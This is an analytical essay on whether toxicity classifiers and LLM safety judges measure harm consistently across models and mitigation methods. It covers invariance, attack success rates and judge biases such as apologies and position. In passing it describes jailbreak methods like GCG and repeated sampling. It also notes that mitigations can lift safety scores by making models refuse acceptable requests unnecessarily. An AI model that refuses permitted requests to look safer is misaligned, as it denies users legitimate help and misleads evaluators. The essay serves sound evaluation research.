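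*Measurement invariance versus selection invariance* (2008) examines what happens when an invariant test of a graded construct is used to make a yes-or-no decision. If two groups have different averages on the construct but the same spread, the test detects a larger share of true positives in the group with the higher average and clears a larger share of true negatives in the other group. The same effect appears in an invented example with four degrees of toxicity, where "toxic" means moderate or severe and the chance of a flag depends only on the degree.

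| Degree of toxicity | Chance of a flag | Responses from A | Responses from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 600 | 800 |
| Slight | 20% | 200 | 120 |
| Moderate | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| Severe | 95% | 100 | 20 |

The classifier's false negative rate is 22.5% for A and about 31% for B, and its false positive rate is 6.5% for A and 4.3% for B. It misses more of B's remaining toxic responses because they are mostly moderate, and it wrongly flags fewer of B's harmless responses because more of them are entirely innocent. The classifier is invariant across A and B if θ is the degree of toxicity, but not if θ is only whether a response is toxic.

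Unequal error rates therefore don't prove that a classifier responds to style. In this example they also don't distort the ranking, since B has fewer responses than A at or above every degree of toxicity and receives fewer flags, 95 against 207. Rankings become ambiguous when one method has more toxic responses but the other's are more severe. With the same chances of being flagged, 110 moderate responses produce about 66 flags and 100 severe ones produce 95. An evaluator who counts toxic responses would call a ranking by flags wrong here, while one who cares about severity might prefer it.

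### Does tone belong to the construct?

Whether a classifier should react to an apology depends on its definition of harm. Perspective's definition concerns rudeness, so politeness is part of what it measures. "Your argument is stupid" and "Sorry, but I think your argument has a flaw" both reject an argument, but the second should get a lower score. But a guard model whose policy concerns usable harmful instructions should give a bomb recipe the same verdict whether or not it opens with an apology.

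An artifact distorts a comparison only if the methods differ in how often they produce it. Borsboom and colleagues cite an account by Robin Shealy and William Stout in which a test is biased when it measures something besides the intended quantity and the groups differ in that other quantity. If apologies were equally common in equally harmful responses from every method, a guard that was too lenient towards apologies would understate harm everywhere, but its leniency wouldn't favour any method. Safety training tends to make apologies more common, so this leniency is most likely to distort comparisons between a safety-trained model and its base model.

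A judge's reliance on apologies is defensible because most apologies in a chatbot's output come with a refusal. They are therefore good evidence that a response is safe, even though they contribute nothing to its safety. A judge that learned this association would do well in a validation study that used such output, but badly on a method that taught a model to apologise and then comply. Accuracy on one method's responses therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on another's.

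Formality is a harder case than apology. *A Human-centered Evaluation of a Toxicity Detection API* (2023) found that formality is a latent part of Perspective's scores, though the published definition doesn't mention it. Formal writing can be insulting ("I regret to say that people of your background are unfit for this profession"), and informal writing can be friendly ("lol you nailed it"). On a strict reading of the definition, a classifier would be biased if it rated two equally disrespectful texts differently because of their formality.

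But Perspective's scores are also meant to predict readers' reactions. If readers find slang ruder than formal wording, a classifier that scores slang higher is predicting their reactions correctly, and formality is part of perceived toxicity. An evaluator may still object that perceived toxicity is the wrong construct, for instance because it penalises dialects that some readers dislike. Predicting those readers' reactions more accurately would not answer that objection.

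The distinction affects how to interpret a detoxified model's score. Developers train assistants to write careful, fairly formal prose, so some of the drop in a Perspective score after such training may come from formality alone. An evaluator can count that part as an improvement when assessing how readers would react, but should not when assessing whether the model expresses less contempt.

A single policy can also treat tone differently across categories. Many guard models cover both harassment and weapons, and a softer tone can make a reply less harassing but doesn't make weapon instructions less useful. Sometimes a policy explicitly includes a feature that looks stylistic, such as the health-resource links that Llama Guard requires. An overall verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" hides these differences, so an evaluator needs to decide for each category which wording changes should not affect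 the verdict.

A classifier may not apply the definition it is given. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition to their prompts, the gap for women remained, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. The definition does not list immigrants, and one model then stopped treating many hostile statements about them as hate speech, so adding the definition changed the construct for that group.

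### When can attack success rates be compared?

An attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which a jailbreak gets the model to comply, according to a judge. Chouldechova and colleagues treat it as an estimate of an underlying probability and give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the reported rates must validly measure those probabilities, which they call measurement validity.

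Their analogy is a medical trial. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one can't show that the new drug is better, however many patients take part. The equivalent mistake in red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) is easier to miss because both numbers have the same name.

Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to make the underlying probability explicit by specifying a criterion for which responses count as undesirable, a distribution of harmful goals from which the prompts come, and the conditions of the attack. The criterion represents an ideal verdict, which the judge only approximates. A precise criterion can still be a bad one. If evaluators defined an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus", they could measure it perfectly but would learn nothing about safety.

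One of their cases concerns two jailbreaks against a Llama 2 model. The published success rates were 89% for Generation Exploitation, which samples responses under many different decoding settings, and 31% for GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. Generation Exploitation had 392 attempts at each prompt, and a scoring model selected the most promising response. GCG was judged on a single response. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. Because one rate reflects the best of 392 attempts and the other reflects a single attempt, they would not be comparable even with a perfect judge.

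Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled repeatedly from Llama 2 models under fixed settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures (higher temperatures make word choice more random), but the chance of at least one success in 49 samples rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many prompts but gave others a small chance where they had practically none before. Small chances add up over repeated attempts, so a 5% chance per attempt becomes a 92% chance of at least one success in 49.

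A mitigation method that makes a model's output less varied may lower the highest toxicity score among 25 samples without lowering the average. Expected maximum toxicity would then fall, correctly reflecting an improvement in the worst case, but this would not mean that the output was less toxic in general.

The prompts can also undermine validity. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from a large jailbreak study against the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. They found that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, arguably for seven, and not for two. Other prompts in the same collection asked for tips on adult dating apps. Answering such questions worsens a model's safety score even though the behavior is acceptable, so a mitigation method can improve the score by making the model refuse them unnecessarily.

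Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare on other models. They also discuss HarmBench, whose developers fixed the response length for every model after finding that attack success rates fell as responses got longer. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that length itself reduces harm, because adding text to the end of a harmful response doesn't make it harmless unless the addition retracts what came before. They suspect that the judge's error rates vary with length. If so, fixing the length removes one difference between models but leaves any others that affect the judge's errors.

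The two conditions are hard to meet because nobody can observe the ideal verdict directly. Chouldechova and colleagues encounter this problem in their own work. Simply resampling the original prompts 50 times succeeded on 83% of them, close to the 88% that another study reported for its best jailbreak, but they note that the two figures are not directly comparable because the judges differed. They mainly recommend defining the target and then reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack. A comparison of mitigation methods should therefore report separate error rates for each method.

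### Can a theory of exams apply to generated text?

Psychometric models were designed for people who answer questions, and some researchers object to using them on language models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare a personality test for a chatbot to a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Test developers calibrate their questions on a particular human population, which doesn't include language models. The trait itself may not exist in a language model, or may take a different form.

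This objection is strong against claims that a model is extraverted or intelligent in the human sense. It is weaker against toxicity evaluation, which measures texts. People can judge whether a text is insulting or contains working instructions for a weapon without attributing any trait to its author. The definition of invariance requires only scores, groups and a stated construct, which an evaluator can supply. Borsboom and colleagues similarly say that the technical side of invariance is mathematical and applies readily outside cognitive testing, although its meaning may change.

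Sühr and colleagues use Meredith's definition of invariance, call invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations, and discuss applying it to comparisons between language models. They criticize researchers for transferring human tests to models without checking whether invariance holds.

However, the reply defends only the definition, not every model psychometricians have built on it. The factor model treats the construct as the common cause of the item scores and, in its usual form, assumes that the remaining errors are unrelated. Two classifiers trained on the same comments are likely to make some of the same mistakes, which breaks that assumption. Toxicity also depends on readers, who disagree. If one group of readers finds a joke hateful and another finds it harmless, the response containing it has no single θ until the evaluator specifies whose judgement counts.

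The political scientist Christian Welzel and his colleagues argue that invariance tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to meaning. When a country's average is close to the end of a scale, its answers vary little, which weakens the correlations between items and makes the loadings look too small. Welzel's group prefers to check whether a measure correlates as expected with other measures. Defenders of invariance testing reply that those correlations are informative only if the scores are comparable. A well-mitigated model raises a similar problem because nearly all its toxicity scores are close to zero. A low loading on its output could mean that the classifier no longer measures toxicity well, or just that the output contains very little toxicity.

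## What do human ratings reveal about classifier errors on different systems?

Comparing a classifier's scores with human ratings of a model's output can show whether the classifier still works when the model rarely writes anything toxic. Welbl and colleagues made this comparison in 2021 for three mitigation methods and several combinations of them.

### Human ratings of detoxified models

"Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models" tested three mitigations on a model with 1.4 billion parameters: filtering its training data with Perspective, filtering its output with a separate classifier, and steering it with PPLM. For each version of the model, people rated 300 continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The continuations were up to 100 tokens long and ended with a complete sentence. At least three raters from a pool of 49 assessed each one, following a lightly adapted version of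 Perspective's annotation instructions. The raters judged only whether the continuation added to the toxicity of the prompt.

A random selection would have contained very few texts with high Perspective scores, so the researchers sorted the candidates into four score bands. They took 35% of each sample from each of the two lower bands and 15% from each of the two upper ones. When they calculated average toxicity, they weighted the ratings to correct for this selection.

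Versions with lower Perspective scores generally had lower average human ratings too, so the classifier put them in roughly the right order. This is reassuring for a developer choosing a method. However, the versions ranged from unmitigated to heavily mitigated, and with differences that large, a classifier can get the order roughly right even if its errors differ considerably between versions.

Individual high scores became much less reliable under stronger mitigation. Among outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75, the average score stayed near 0.85 for every method, but Welbl and colleagues found that the average human rating dropped almost to zero under the strongest mitigation, where most of these outputs were false positives. Examples from one heavily filtered model include a description of a beer flavoured with fennel pollen, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass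 and bassoon lessons, which scored 0.95. The end of this trend rests on little data, since the version that combined all three methods had only three samples scoring above 0.75.

### False alarms and the base rate

These results may not mean that Perspective became less accurate on detoxified text. A classifier that is measurement invariant is usually not predictively invariant, so false alarms can become most of what it flags even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier always misses 10% of toxic outputs and flags 5% of harmless ones. If a mitigation method cuts the base rate of toxicity from 20% to 2%, false alarms rise from about 18% of flagged outputs to about 73%.

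| Out of 1,000 outputs | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Harmless and flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 82% | 27% |

Most flags are wrong after mitigation only because little toxicity is left to find, so the share of flags that people confirm cannot show whether the classifier's errors changed.

An evaluator could settle the question by starting from the human ratings instead. For each method, they would calculate how often the classifier flags outputs that people judged harmless and how often it misses outputs that people judged toxic. In the table, the classifier flags 40 of 800 harmless outputs before mitigation and 49 of 980 afterwards, which is 5% both times.

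Welbl and colleagues do not report these rates, but their automatic results suggest that Perspective's false positive rate fell after filtering. On non-toxic prompts, the probability of toxicity (at least one flag in 25 attempts) was 0.44 for the unmitigated model and 0.01 for the model with both the strictest training filter and the output filter. If each attempt had the same independent chance of a flag, Perspective flagged about 2.3% of the unmitigated model's outputs and 0.04% of the filtered model's. At most 4 in 10,000 of the filtered model's outputs could therefore be false alarms. If even a tenth of the unmitigated model's flags were wrong, it had about 23 false alarms per 10,000 outputs.

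This estimate is rough because some prompts provoke toxicity much more often than others. But a fall would make sense, because the training filter also removed harmless text that Perspective wrongly flags, which gave the filtered model less opportunity to learn to write that kind of text. If there was a fall, part of the drop in the automatic score came from avoiding Perspective's mistakes rather than toxicity. The human ratings confirm that the filtered models improved, but the automatic score may overstate the improvement.

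The false negative rate is harder to estimate. Most of a detoxified model's output has a low score, but only about 105 of the 300 rated texts came from the lowest score band. Even if the raters had found none of those 105 toxic, up to about 3% of all texts in the band could be toxic. That is far more than the share of output that Perspective flagged, so the classifier could have missed more toxic texts than it caught.

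Another result is less direct evidence that Perspective deteriorated than it first appears. Welbl and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between human ratings and the scores of two classifiers, Perspective and the one they had used as an output filter. A value of 1 would mean that people and the classifier ranked the texts in the same order, and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated.

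| Version of the model | Perspective | Output-filter classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| PPLM | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Output filter | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Strictest training filter and output filter | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| All three methods | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Perspective's correlation with human ratings fell after filtering but not after steering. Some decline is likely whenever few texts are toxic, because the texts then vary less in toxicity. That can't be the whole explanation, since the other classifier's correlation fell much less on the same texts and ratings.

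The way the researchers chose the texts may account for the rest. They aimed to take 30% of each sample from texts that Perspective scored above 0.5, and for a heavily filtered model many of those are false alarms. The samples therefore contain unusually many of Perspective's mistakes but not of the other classifier's. A random sample of each model's output might show a smaller difference between the two classifiers.

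The raters also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.49 on the unmitigated model's output and 0.48 across all versions. Sarcasm, news reports about violence and quotations of toxic text were common sources of ambiguity. Raters' toxic labels are also more likely to be wrong when toxic text is rare. If 2% of a model's outputs were truly toxic and raters wrongly called 2% of the harmless ones toxic, about half of their toxic labels would be wrong.

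### Identity terms and dialect

Many of Perspective's false positives mention minority groups. Among outputs that scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the unmitigated model and 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter. For "Muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 randomly chosen continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

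The jump from 4.1% to 30.2% in the share of flagged texts containing "gay" could have occurred without any change in how Perspective scores the word. Out of 1,000 flagged texts from the unmitigated model, 41 contain it. If mitigation removed 90% of the other 959 and none of the 41, about 96 others would remain, and "gay" would appear in 30% of the flagged texts with no new false alarms.

Although only 0.7% of the unmitigated model's outputs contained the word "gay", the word can still distort a comparison between methods. Perspective flagged these texts about six times as often as the average text. Some of them were hateful, but others were not. If one method makes a model write about gay people more often than another does, Perspective will wrongly flag more of its outputs, even if both models are equally respectful.

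Welbl and colleagues also prompted models with tweets in African-American English and in white-aligned English. For the model with the strictest training filter, the probability of toxicity was 0.22 after the African-American English tweets and 0.14 after the white-aligned ones. Human raters gave 100 continuations of each kind average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. Welbl and colleagues take the similar human ratings as a sign of the limits of automatic evaluation.

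However, the automatic figures are the chance of at least one flag in 25 attempts, while the human figures are averages over single continuations. Under the same assumption of equal, independent chances, 0.22 and 0.14 correspond to flagging about 1.0% and 0.6% of individual continuations. With a sample of 100 per dialect, the standard error of the difference between the human averages is about 5 percentage points, far too large to detect a gap of 0.4 points. The ratings therefore neither confirm nor contradict the automatic gap. A better test would have people rate the flagged continuations from both dialects, along with a large sample of the unflagged ones.

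The raters may also have had biases about dialect. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions left out the reminders about race and dialect that other researchers have used to reduce such bias.

### Side-by-side comparisons of methods

Liu and colleagues had people compare DExperts directly with other methods instead of rating texts one at a time. For 120 non-toxic prompts, they paired DExperts continuations with continuations from unmodified GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi and a version of GPT-2 further trained on non-toxic text. Three crowd workers judged each of the 960 pairs. They chose DExperts as less toxic more often than each alternative, and Perspective also gave it the lowest toxicity of the five. Because every pair included DExperts, the ratings can be used to check Perspective's placement of DExperts first, but not its ranking of the other four.

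People chose DExperts as less toxic 10% more often than they chose unmodified GPT-2. Perspective's results imply that it flagged only about 3% of GPT-2's continuations, again assuming equal and independent chances. Much of the human preference must therefore come from pairs in which Perspective would have flagged neither text. Welbl and colleagues warn that side-by-side comparisons can emphasise minor changes to text that was already non-toxic. A small but consistent difference in politeness could produce a clear preference without much difference in the number of toxic outputs.

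Evaluations can also agree on which method is better overall but disagree on where it is better. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026) compared two ways of having a language model rewrite harmful text. In one, the model changed only phrases marked as harmful, and in the other it could rewrite the whole sentence. Thirty-one raters each compared the two rewrites of the same 60 texts, judging how well they removed harm and kept the meaning. Free rewriting won on 39 texts and marked-phrase rewriting on 15, with no clear winner on six.

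Nearly all of this advantage came from the 30 texts that Park had classed as mildly harmful, where free rewriting won 26 to 1. On the 30 strongly harmful texts, it lost 13 to 14. Two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, also preferred free rewriting overall, but their preference was almost the same for mild and strong texts. On a set of mostly strongly harmful texts, people's preferences would have been nearly tied, while the judges would still have preferred free rewriting. Park's division into mild and strong had no independent validation, so the pattern needs replication. The ratings also reflect a broader preference than toxicity alone.

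A model can also get a low toxicity score because it no longer produces meaningful text. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that change a few of a model's internal parameters to suppress harmful answers. After one such edit, unsafe responses to 50 test prompts largely disappeared, but three of the models produced almost nothing except repetition, such as the word "car" again and again. The judge correctly labeled this output harmless, so the problem is comparing methods on harmlessness alone. PPLM sometimes produces repetitive text too, and Welbl and colleagues removed such samples before the human evaluation, so their ratings for PPLM cover only the output that remained readable.

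### Accuracy that depends on the model

Recent studies have tested safety judges in the same way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares the verdicts of four judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels of responses to harmful requests, most of which used jailbreaks. The responses came from two small models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and two larger ones, Gemma 27B and Qwen3 32B. A response counted as harmful if the model at least partly complied, even if its instructions would not have worked.

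The main comparison used 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for every combination of model and attack. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time, and differences in the base rate cannot explain differences in accuracy. The judges did little better than guessing on average, and their accuracy depended on which model had written the response. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama's responses to undisguised harmful requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall.

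Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict did not solve the problem. Scores from JailJudge, another of the four, barely separated Llama's harmful responses from its harmless ones at any threshold.

Combining judges did not help much either. The panel's average scores showed no clear relation to the human ratings, and on some types of request the judges were nearly unanimous but wrong. A panel can correct individual mistakes only if its members make different ones, and these judges shared many of their errors. When all the other judges had misjudged a response, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

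But the way the researchers selected responses makes the judges look less accurate than they would in an ordinary evaluation. People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. StrongREJECT had therefore misclassified every harmless response in the dataset, and the dataset left out most plain refusals, which any judge would classify correctly. Suppose a model writes 1,000 harmless responses, of which 900 are plain refusals that a judge always gets right and 100 are confusing responses that it gets right half the time. The judge is 95% accurate overall but only 50% accurate on the confusing responses. If StrongREJECT flags only confusing responses, the study would report 50%.

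The dataset leaves out harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, and other judges may well have missed many of the same ones. The study therefore probably overstates false positive rates and understates false negative rates.

People confirmed only 1,437 of StrongREJECT's 6,642 flags, or 22%. Most jailbreak attempts fail, so the base rate of harmful responses is low, and even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false flags. If 2% of all responses were harmful and StrongREJECT caught 90% of them, a false positive rate of just under 7% would produce this result.

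Balancing the labels does not make the comparison between models fully reliable. Each model's harmless responses are the ones StrongREJECT misclassified, and these may be more confusing for Llama than for Gemma even if a judge's false positive rate across all responses is the same for both models. The study is good evidence that judges handle difficult responses differently depending on the model, but it does not show how much their overall error rates differ between models.

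The study also did not test the effects of specific defences, so it does not show whether classifier errors differ across mitigation methods. Its result makes such differences plausible, because the four models differ in size, design and training. The researchers note that some defences train a model to produce incoherent text when it receives a harmful request, which might be even harder to judge.

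### What relative grading assumes

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about error-prone judges. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, produced for an engineering consortium, they tested eight models with 264 harmful requests, both in plain form and as jailbreaks. Their evaluator, which combines several language models, missed 16.4% of the responses that humans labeled hazardous and flagged 37.9% of those they labeled safe. They warn against treating the absolute rates as precise but consider the evaluator stable enough to grade each system relative to a fixed reference system.

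A system's grade depends on its rate of flagged responses divided by the reference system's rate. A ratio of 3 or more is graded "Poor", and one from 1.5 to below 3 is graded "Fair". Maple and colleagues intend this comparison to offset part of the error that all systems share.

If an evaluator's error rates are the same for every system, the systems stay in the right order, but the errors don't cancel out when one system's reported rate is divided by another's. Suppose the evaluator misses 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 10% of safe ones. If the reference system gives hazardous responses 5% of the time and another system 20% of the time, their reported rates are 13.7% and 24.7%. The second system is four times as hazardous, which would make it "Poor", but its reported ratio is 1.8, so it is graded "Fair".

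If the classifier's error rates differ between systems, even its ranking of them can be wrong. Relative grading therefore depends on roughly equal error rates, just as an absolute comparison does.

The benchmark's figures show that the evaluator's error rates vary between sets of responses. If it flagged 37.9% of safe responses in every set, every reported rate would be at least 37.9% under the observed-rate equation. But the overall rates were 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for jailbreaks. For plain requests about violent crime, the rate was 1.56% (3 of 192 responses), so the evaluator's false positive rate there was below 2% unless it missed many harmful responses.

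The human-labelled responses were presumably harder to assess than most in the benchmark, because they came from jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues say that such responses are harder for both people and automated judges.

This variation also affects the benchmark's main result, the "resilience gap", which is the increase in the share of responses flagged when plain requests become jailbreaks. The gap averaged 7.57 percentage points. If nearly all responses were safe, a false positive rate about 8 points higher on jailbreaks would be enough to produce it. Classifier errors could also make the gap look too small. Three of the eight models had fewer responses flagged on jailbreaks than on plain requests, and Maple and colleagues cannot yet tell whether those models recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or gave answers that the evaluator could not decode.

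Maple and colleagues acknowledge that errors may vary by system, attack and type of hazard, and so may not cancel in every comparison. An example from another field shows that such differences can reverse a ranking. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), human experts rated a simulated counsellor with minimal instructions 2.39 out of 5 and one with structured instructions 3.22, while GPT-5.5 rated them 4.61 and 4.14.

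The human labels behind the MLCommons benchmark are too few to check closely whether its evaluator's error rates vary by system. The 859 labels cover 12 systems, an average of about 72 each. Even if all 72 responses from a system were safe, an estimated false positive rate of 37.9% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so a 10-point difference between two systems might not show up clearly in the labels. Nine people labelled an initial set of 40 responses and agreed closely on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88, but a single reviewer labelled the other 819. If that reviewer was more lenient towards one system's style than another's, the measured error rates would reflect the reviewer's bias as well as the evaluator's.

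## Which changes of phrasing move a safety judge?

Human ratings can show that a classifier makes more mistakes on one system's output than on another's, but they rarely show why, because two systems differ in many ways at once. To narrow down the cause, researchers can change how a response reads without changing what it conveys, then check whether the verdict changes. If it does, the responsible feature is called an artifact, which is a surface feature that affects the verdict but is irrelevant to the stated construct.

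### Five artifacts and eleven judges

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 general language models as safety judges, using larger and smaller versions from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts. Five models, two of which also served as judges, generated responses, which the researchers arranged in 2,303 pairs. For each pair, a judge labelled one response as safer or declared a tie. Half of the pairs concerned child sexual abuse material and only 428 concerned toxicity, so the results describe safety judging in general.

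The experiment covered five artifacts:

- Apology: a fixed opening sentence in which the chatbot says sorry and declines to respond, followed by the unchanged answer.
- Authority: an invented source for the answer.
- Halo: a closing offer to help with something else.
- Verbosity: a longer rewording of the same content.
- Position: whether the judge reads the response first or second.

In the first test, the judge compared each response with a copy that contained the artifact. The right answer was always a tie. The researchers recorded the net preference, which is the share of comparisons the altered copy won minus the share it lost. In the second test, the judge compared responses from two different models, and the researchers measured how much a model's win rate changed when they added the artifact to all of its responses. This table gives the range across the 11 judges. Positive figures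 favour the artifact or, for position, the response in first place.

| Artifact | Net preference between near-identical copies (%) | Change in win rate between two models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Position | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |
| Authority | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Halo | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |
| Verbosity | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |

Nine of the judges preferred the apologetic copy by at least 39 points. GPT-4 Turbo had the largest preference, 97% in the detailed results and 98% in the paper's abstract. Command R preferred the other copy by 49 points, and the larger Command R Plus was almost neutral. When the responses came from two different models, an apology still moved the win rate by 10 points or more for five judges. These shifts are much larger than those caused by the judges' inconsistency. When the researchers repeated an identical run, GPT-4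 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes, but the win rate moved by only half a point.

The added sentence both apologises and announces a refusal that doesn't follow, so the experiment can't separate the effect of politeness from that of refusal language. Training data is one likely source of the preference. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guard models, are labelled "unharmful".

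Position had the largest effect on win rates, but an evaluator can correct for it by showing the judge every pair of responses in both orders. There is no similar fix for the effect of an apology, because the apology is part of the response.

The authority result is harder to interpret. Judges that reacted to the invented source mostly rated the response lower, which may be a reasonable response to a vague citation. A genuine reference might not have the same effect.

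Length mattered much less than many researchers had expected. In earlier studies the longer answer often also contained more information, but here it was meant to have the same content as the shorter one. The result doesn't show whether length affects the HarmBench classifier, because it grades one response at a time and is not among the 11 judges.

All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since released much stronger models, but newer judges still have the problem. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 kinds of bias in general evaluation, not safety, and reports that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly susceptible to several of them. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) audited eight safety judges and found that changing how a reply sounded had little effect on most of them but a large effect on a few.

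### Why an apology matters more between identical responses

Responses with an apology won up to 97% of comparisons in one test, but in the other an apology moved win rates by at most 15 points. The results differ because the tests differ in how close the two responses are to begin with.

When a judge compares two versions of a response that differ only in whether they apologize, even a very slight bias toward apologies decides every comparison. A net preference of 97% therefore means that the judge almost always favors the apology, but this bias could still be far too weak to outweigh a real difference in harm.

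When a judge compares two models, the apology changes its choice only if the responses were already close. Suppose a judge prefers model A's response in 500 of 1,000 pairs, and a researcher then adds an apology to all of A's responses. The judge still chooses B's response where it is clearly safer. But if B had only a slight edge in 150 of the pairs, and the apology outweighs it, A now wins 650 pairs and its win rate rises from 50% to 65%. That 15-point increase is the share of pairs close enough for the apology to reverse the judge's choice.

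A comparison of mitigation methods resembles the second test, because it compares different responses from two systems. The effect of an apology can exceed 15 points, though, if the two methods are about equally safe. More of their pairs will then be close, and the effect will approach the one between identical copies. Close pairs are common among current models, which handle most harmful requests safely. If both responses are refusals and only one apologises, the judge should call a tie, but a bias toward apologies may decide the result.

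The effect is also smaller in real comparisons. The researchers added the apology to every response from one model, while a mitigation method might add one to only 40% of responses. If that 40% is typical of all the responses, a 15-point shift would shrink to about 6 points.

### Agreement with people does not predict robustness

Developers usually choose a judge by checking how often it agrees with human annotators. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's data, this agreement is a poor guide to how the judge handles artifacts. Command R Plus had the joint lowest agreement, 62%, but an apology moved its win rates by only 1 point. GPT-4o mini had 69% agreement, and its win rates moved by 12 points. Across the 11 judges, the correlation between agreement and the size of the apology shift is about 0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few judges.

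Some of the disagreement between the judges and the human annotators came from their different instructions. When two responses were equally safe, the researchers encouraged annotators to pick the better-written one but told the judges to call a tie, so a judge could disagree with the annotators by following its instructions.

A judge can also agree with people by relying on cues, such as apologies, that usually accompany safe responses. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors to guess the preferred response in four public sets of paired responses, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The predictors were right 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and did best on MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. These sets concern general quality rather than safety, but a safety judge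 could benefit from the same kind of shortcut.

Larger judges were not consistently more robust. In four of the five families the smaller judge was more sensitive to apologies, but in three of them the larger one was more sensitive to position.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then tried juries, in which several judges vote and the majority decides. One jury contained the larger models, another the smaller ones, and a third only Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They picked these three partly because Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the second response by about as much as Llama 3 70B favoured the first. The third jury was the most robust and agreed with people 70% of the time, close to the best single judge.

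The jury remained sensitive to apologies and position, however. Opposite biases can cancel in a vote, but two of the three jurors were biased toward apologies and the third was neutral. Command R, the only judge clearly biased against apologies, was not on the panel. The researchers chose the jurors using the same data they tested the jury on, so it may do somewhat worse on new responses.

### Restyling the whole response

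Adding a sentence is an artificial change, since few models apologise and then comply in full. Eiras and colleagues tested a more natural change by restyling whole responses. The earlier worked example used only the storytelling results from this experiment. They had a Mistral model rewrite each of the 100 responses as bullet points, as formal news and as a story, with instructions to keep the meaning, keywords and information. A person then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched in 99% to 100% of cases.

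Each cell of this table gives a judge's false negative rate, then its false positive rate.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.12, 0.22 | 0.14, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.48, 0.10 | 0.52, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.04 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04, 0.12 | 0.02, 0.12 | 0.04, 0.16 | 0.02, 0.18 |
| WildGuard | 0.02, 0.12 | 0.02, 0.10 | 0.02, 0.10 | 0.12, 0.06 |

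Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. The news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate but hardly affected the other three judges. Stories had the largest effect. Three of the judges missed more harmful responses and raised fewer false alarms, as though the narrative made every response seem less harmful. Llama Guard 3 instead raised more false alarms.

The same change of style can therefore raise the harmful rate reported by one judge and lower the rate reported by another. In the worked example, 20% of the responses in each style were harmful. The HarmBench classifier's reported rate was lower for stories than for plain prose, but Llama Guard 3's would be higher, at 34.0% for stories and 28.8% for plain prose.

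Each rate is based on only 50 responses, so Llama Guard 3's increase from 6 false alarms to 9 could be chance. The HarmBench classifier missed 18 harmful stories but only 6 harmful originals, which is a clear difference. The human check also used only two categories, so a story may still count as harmful even if its instructions have become vaguer. A judge that reacts to the vagueness would be responding partly to content.

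Everyday paraphrases can change verdicts too. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a small Qwen model answer prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hateful language, and reword each answer several times. They scored all the versions with six guard models and counted how many original answers had at least one rewording that changed the label.

| Guard's score for the original answer | Answers whose label changed |
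|---|---|
| Confidently safe | 0.06% to 0.8% |
| Ambiguous | 24% to 83% |
| Confidently unsafe | 36% to 75% |

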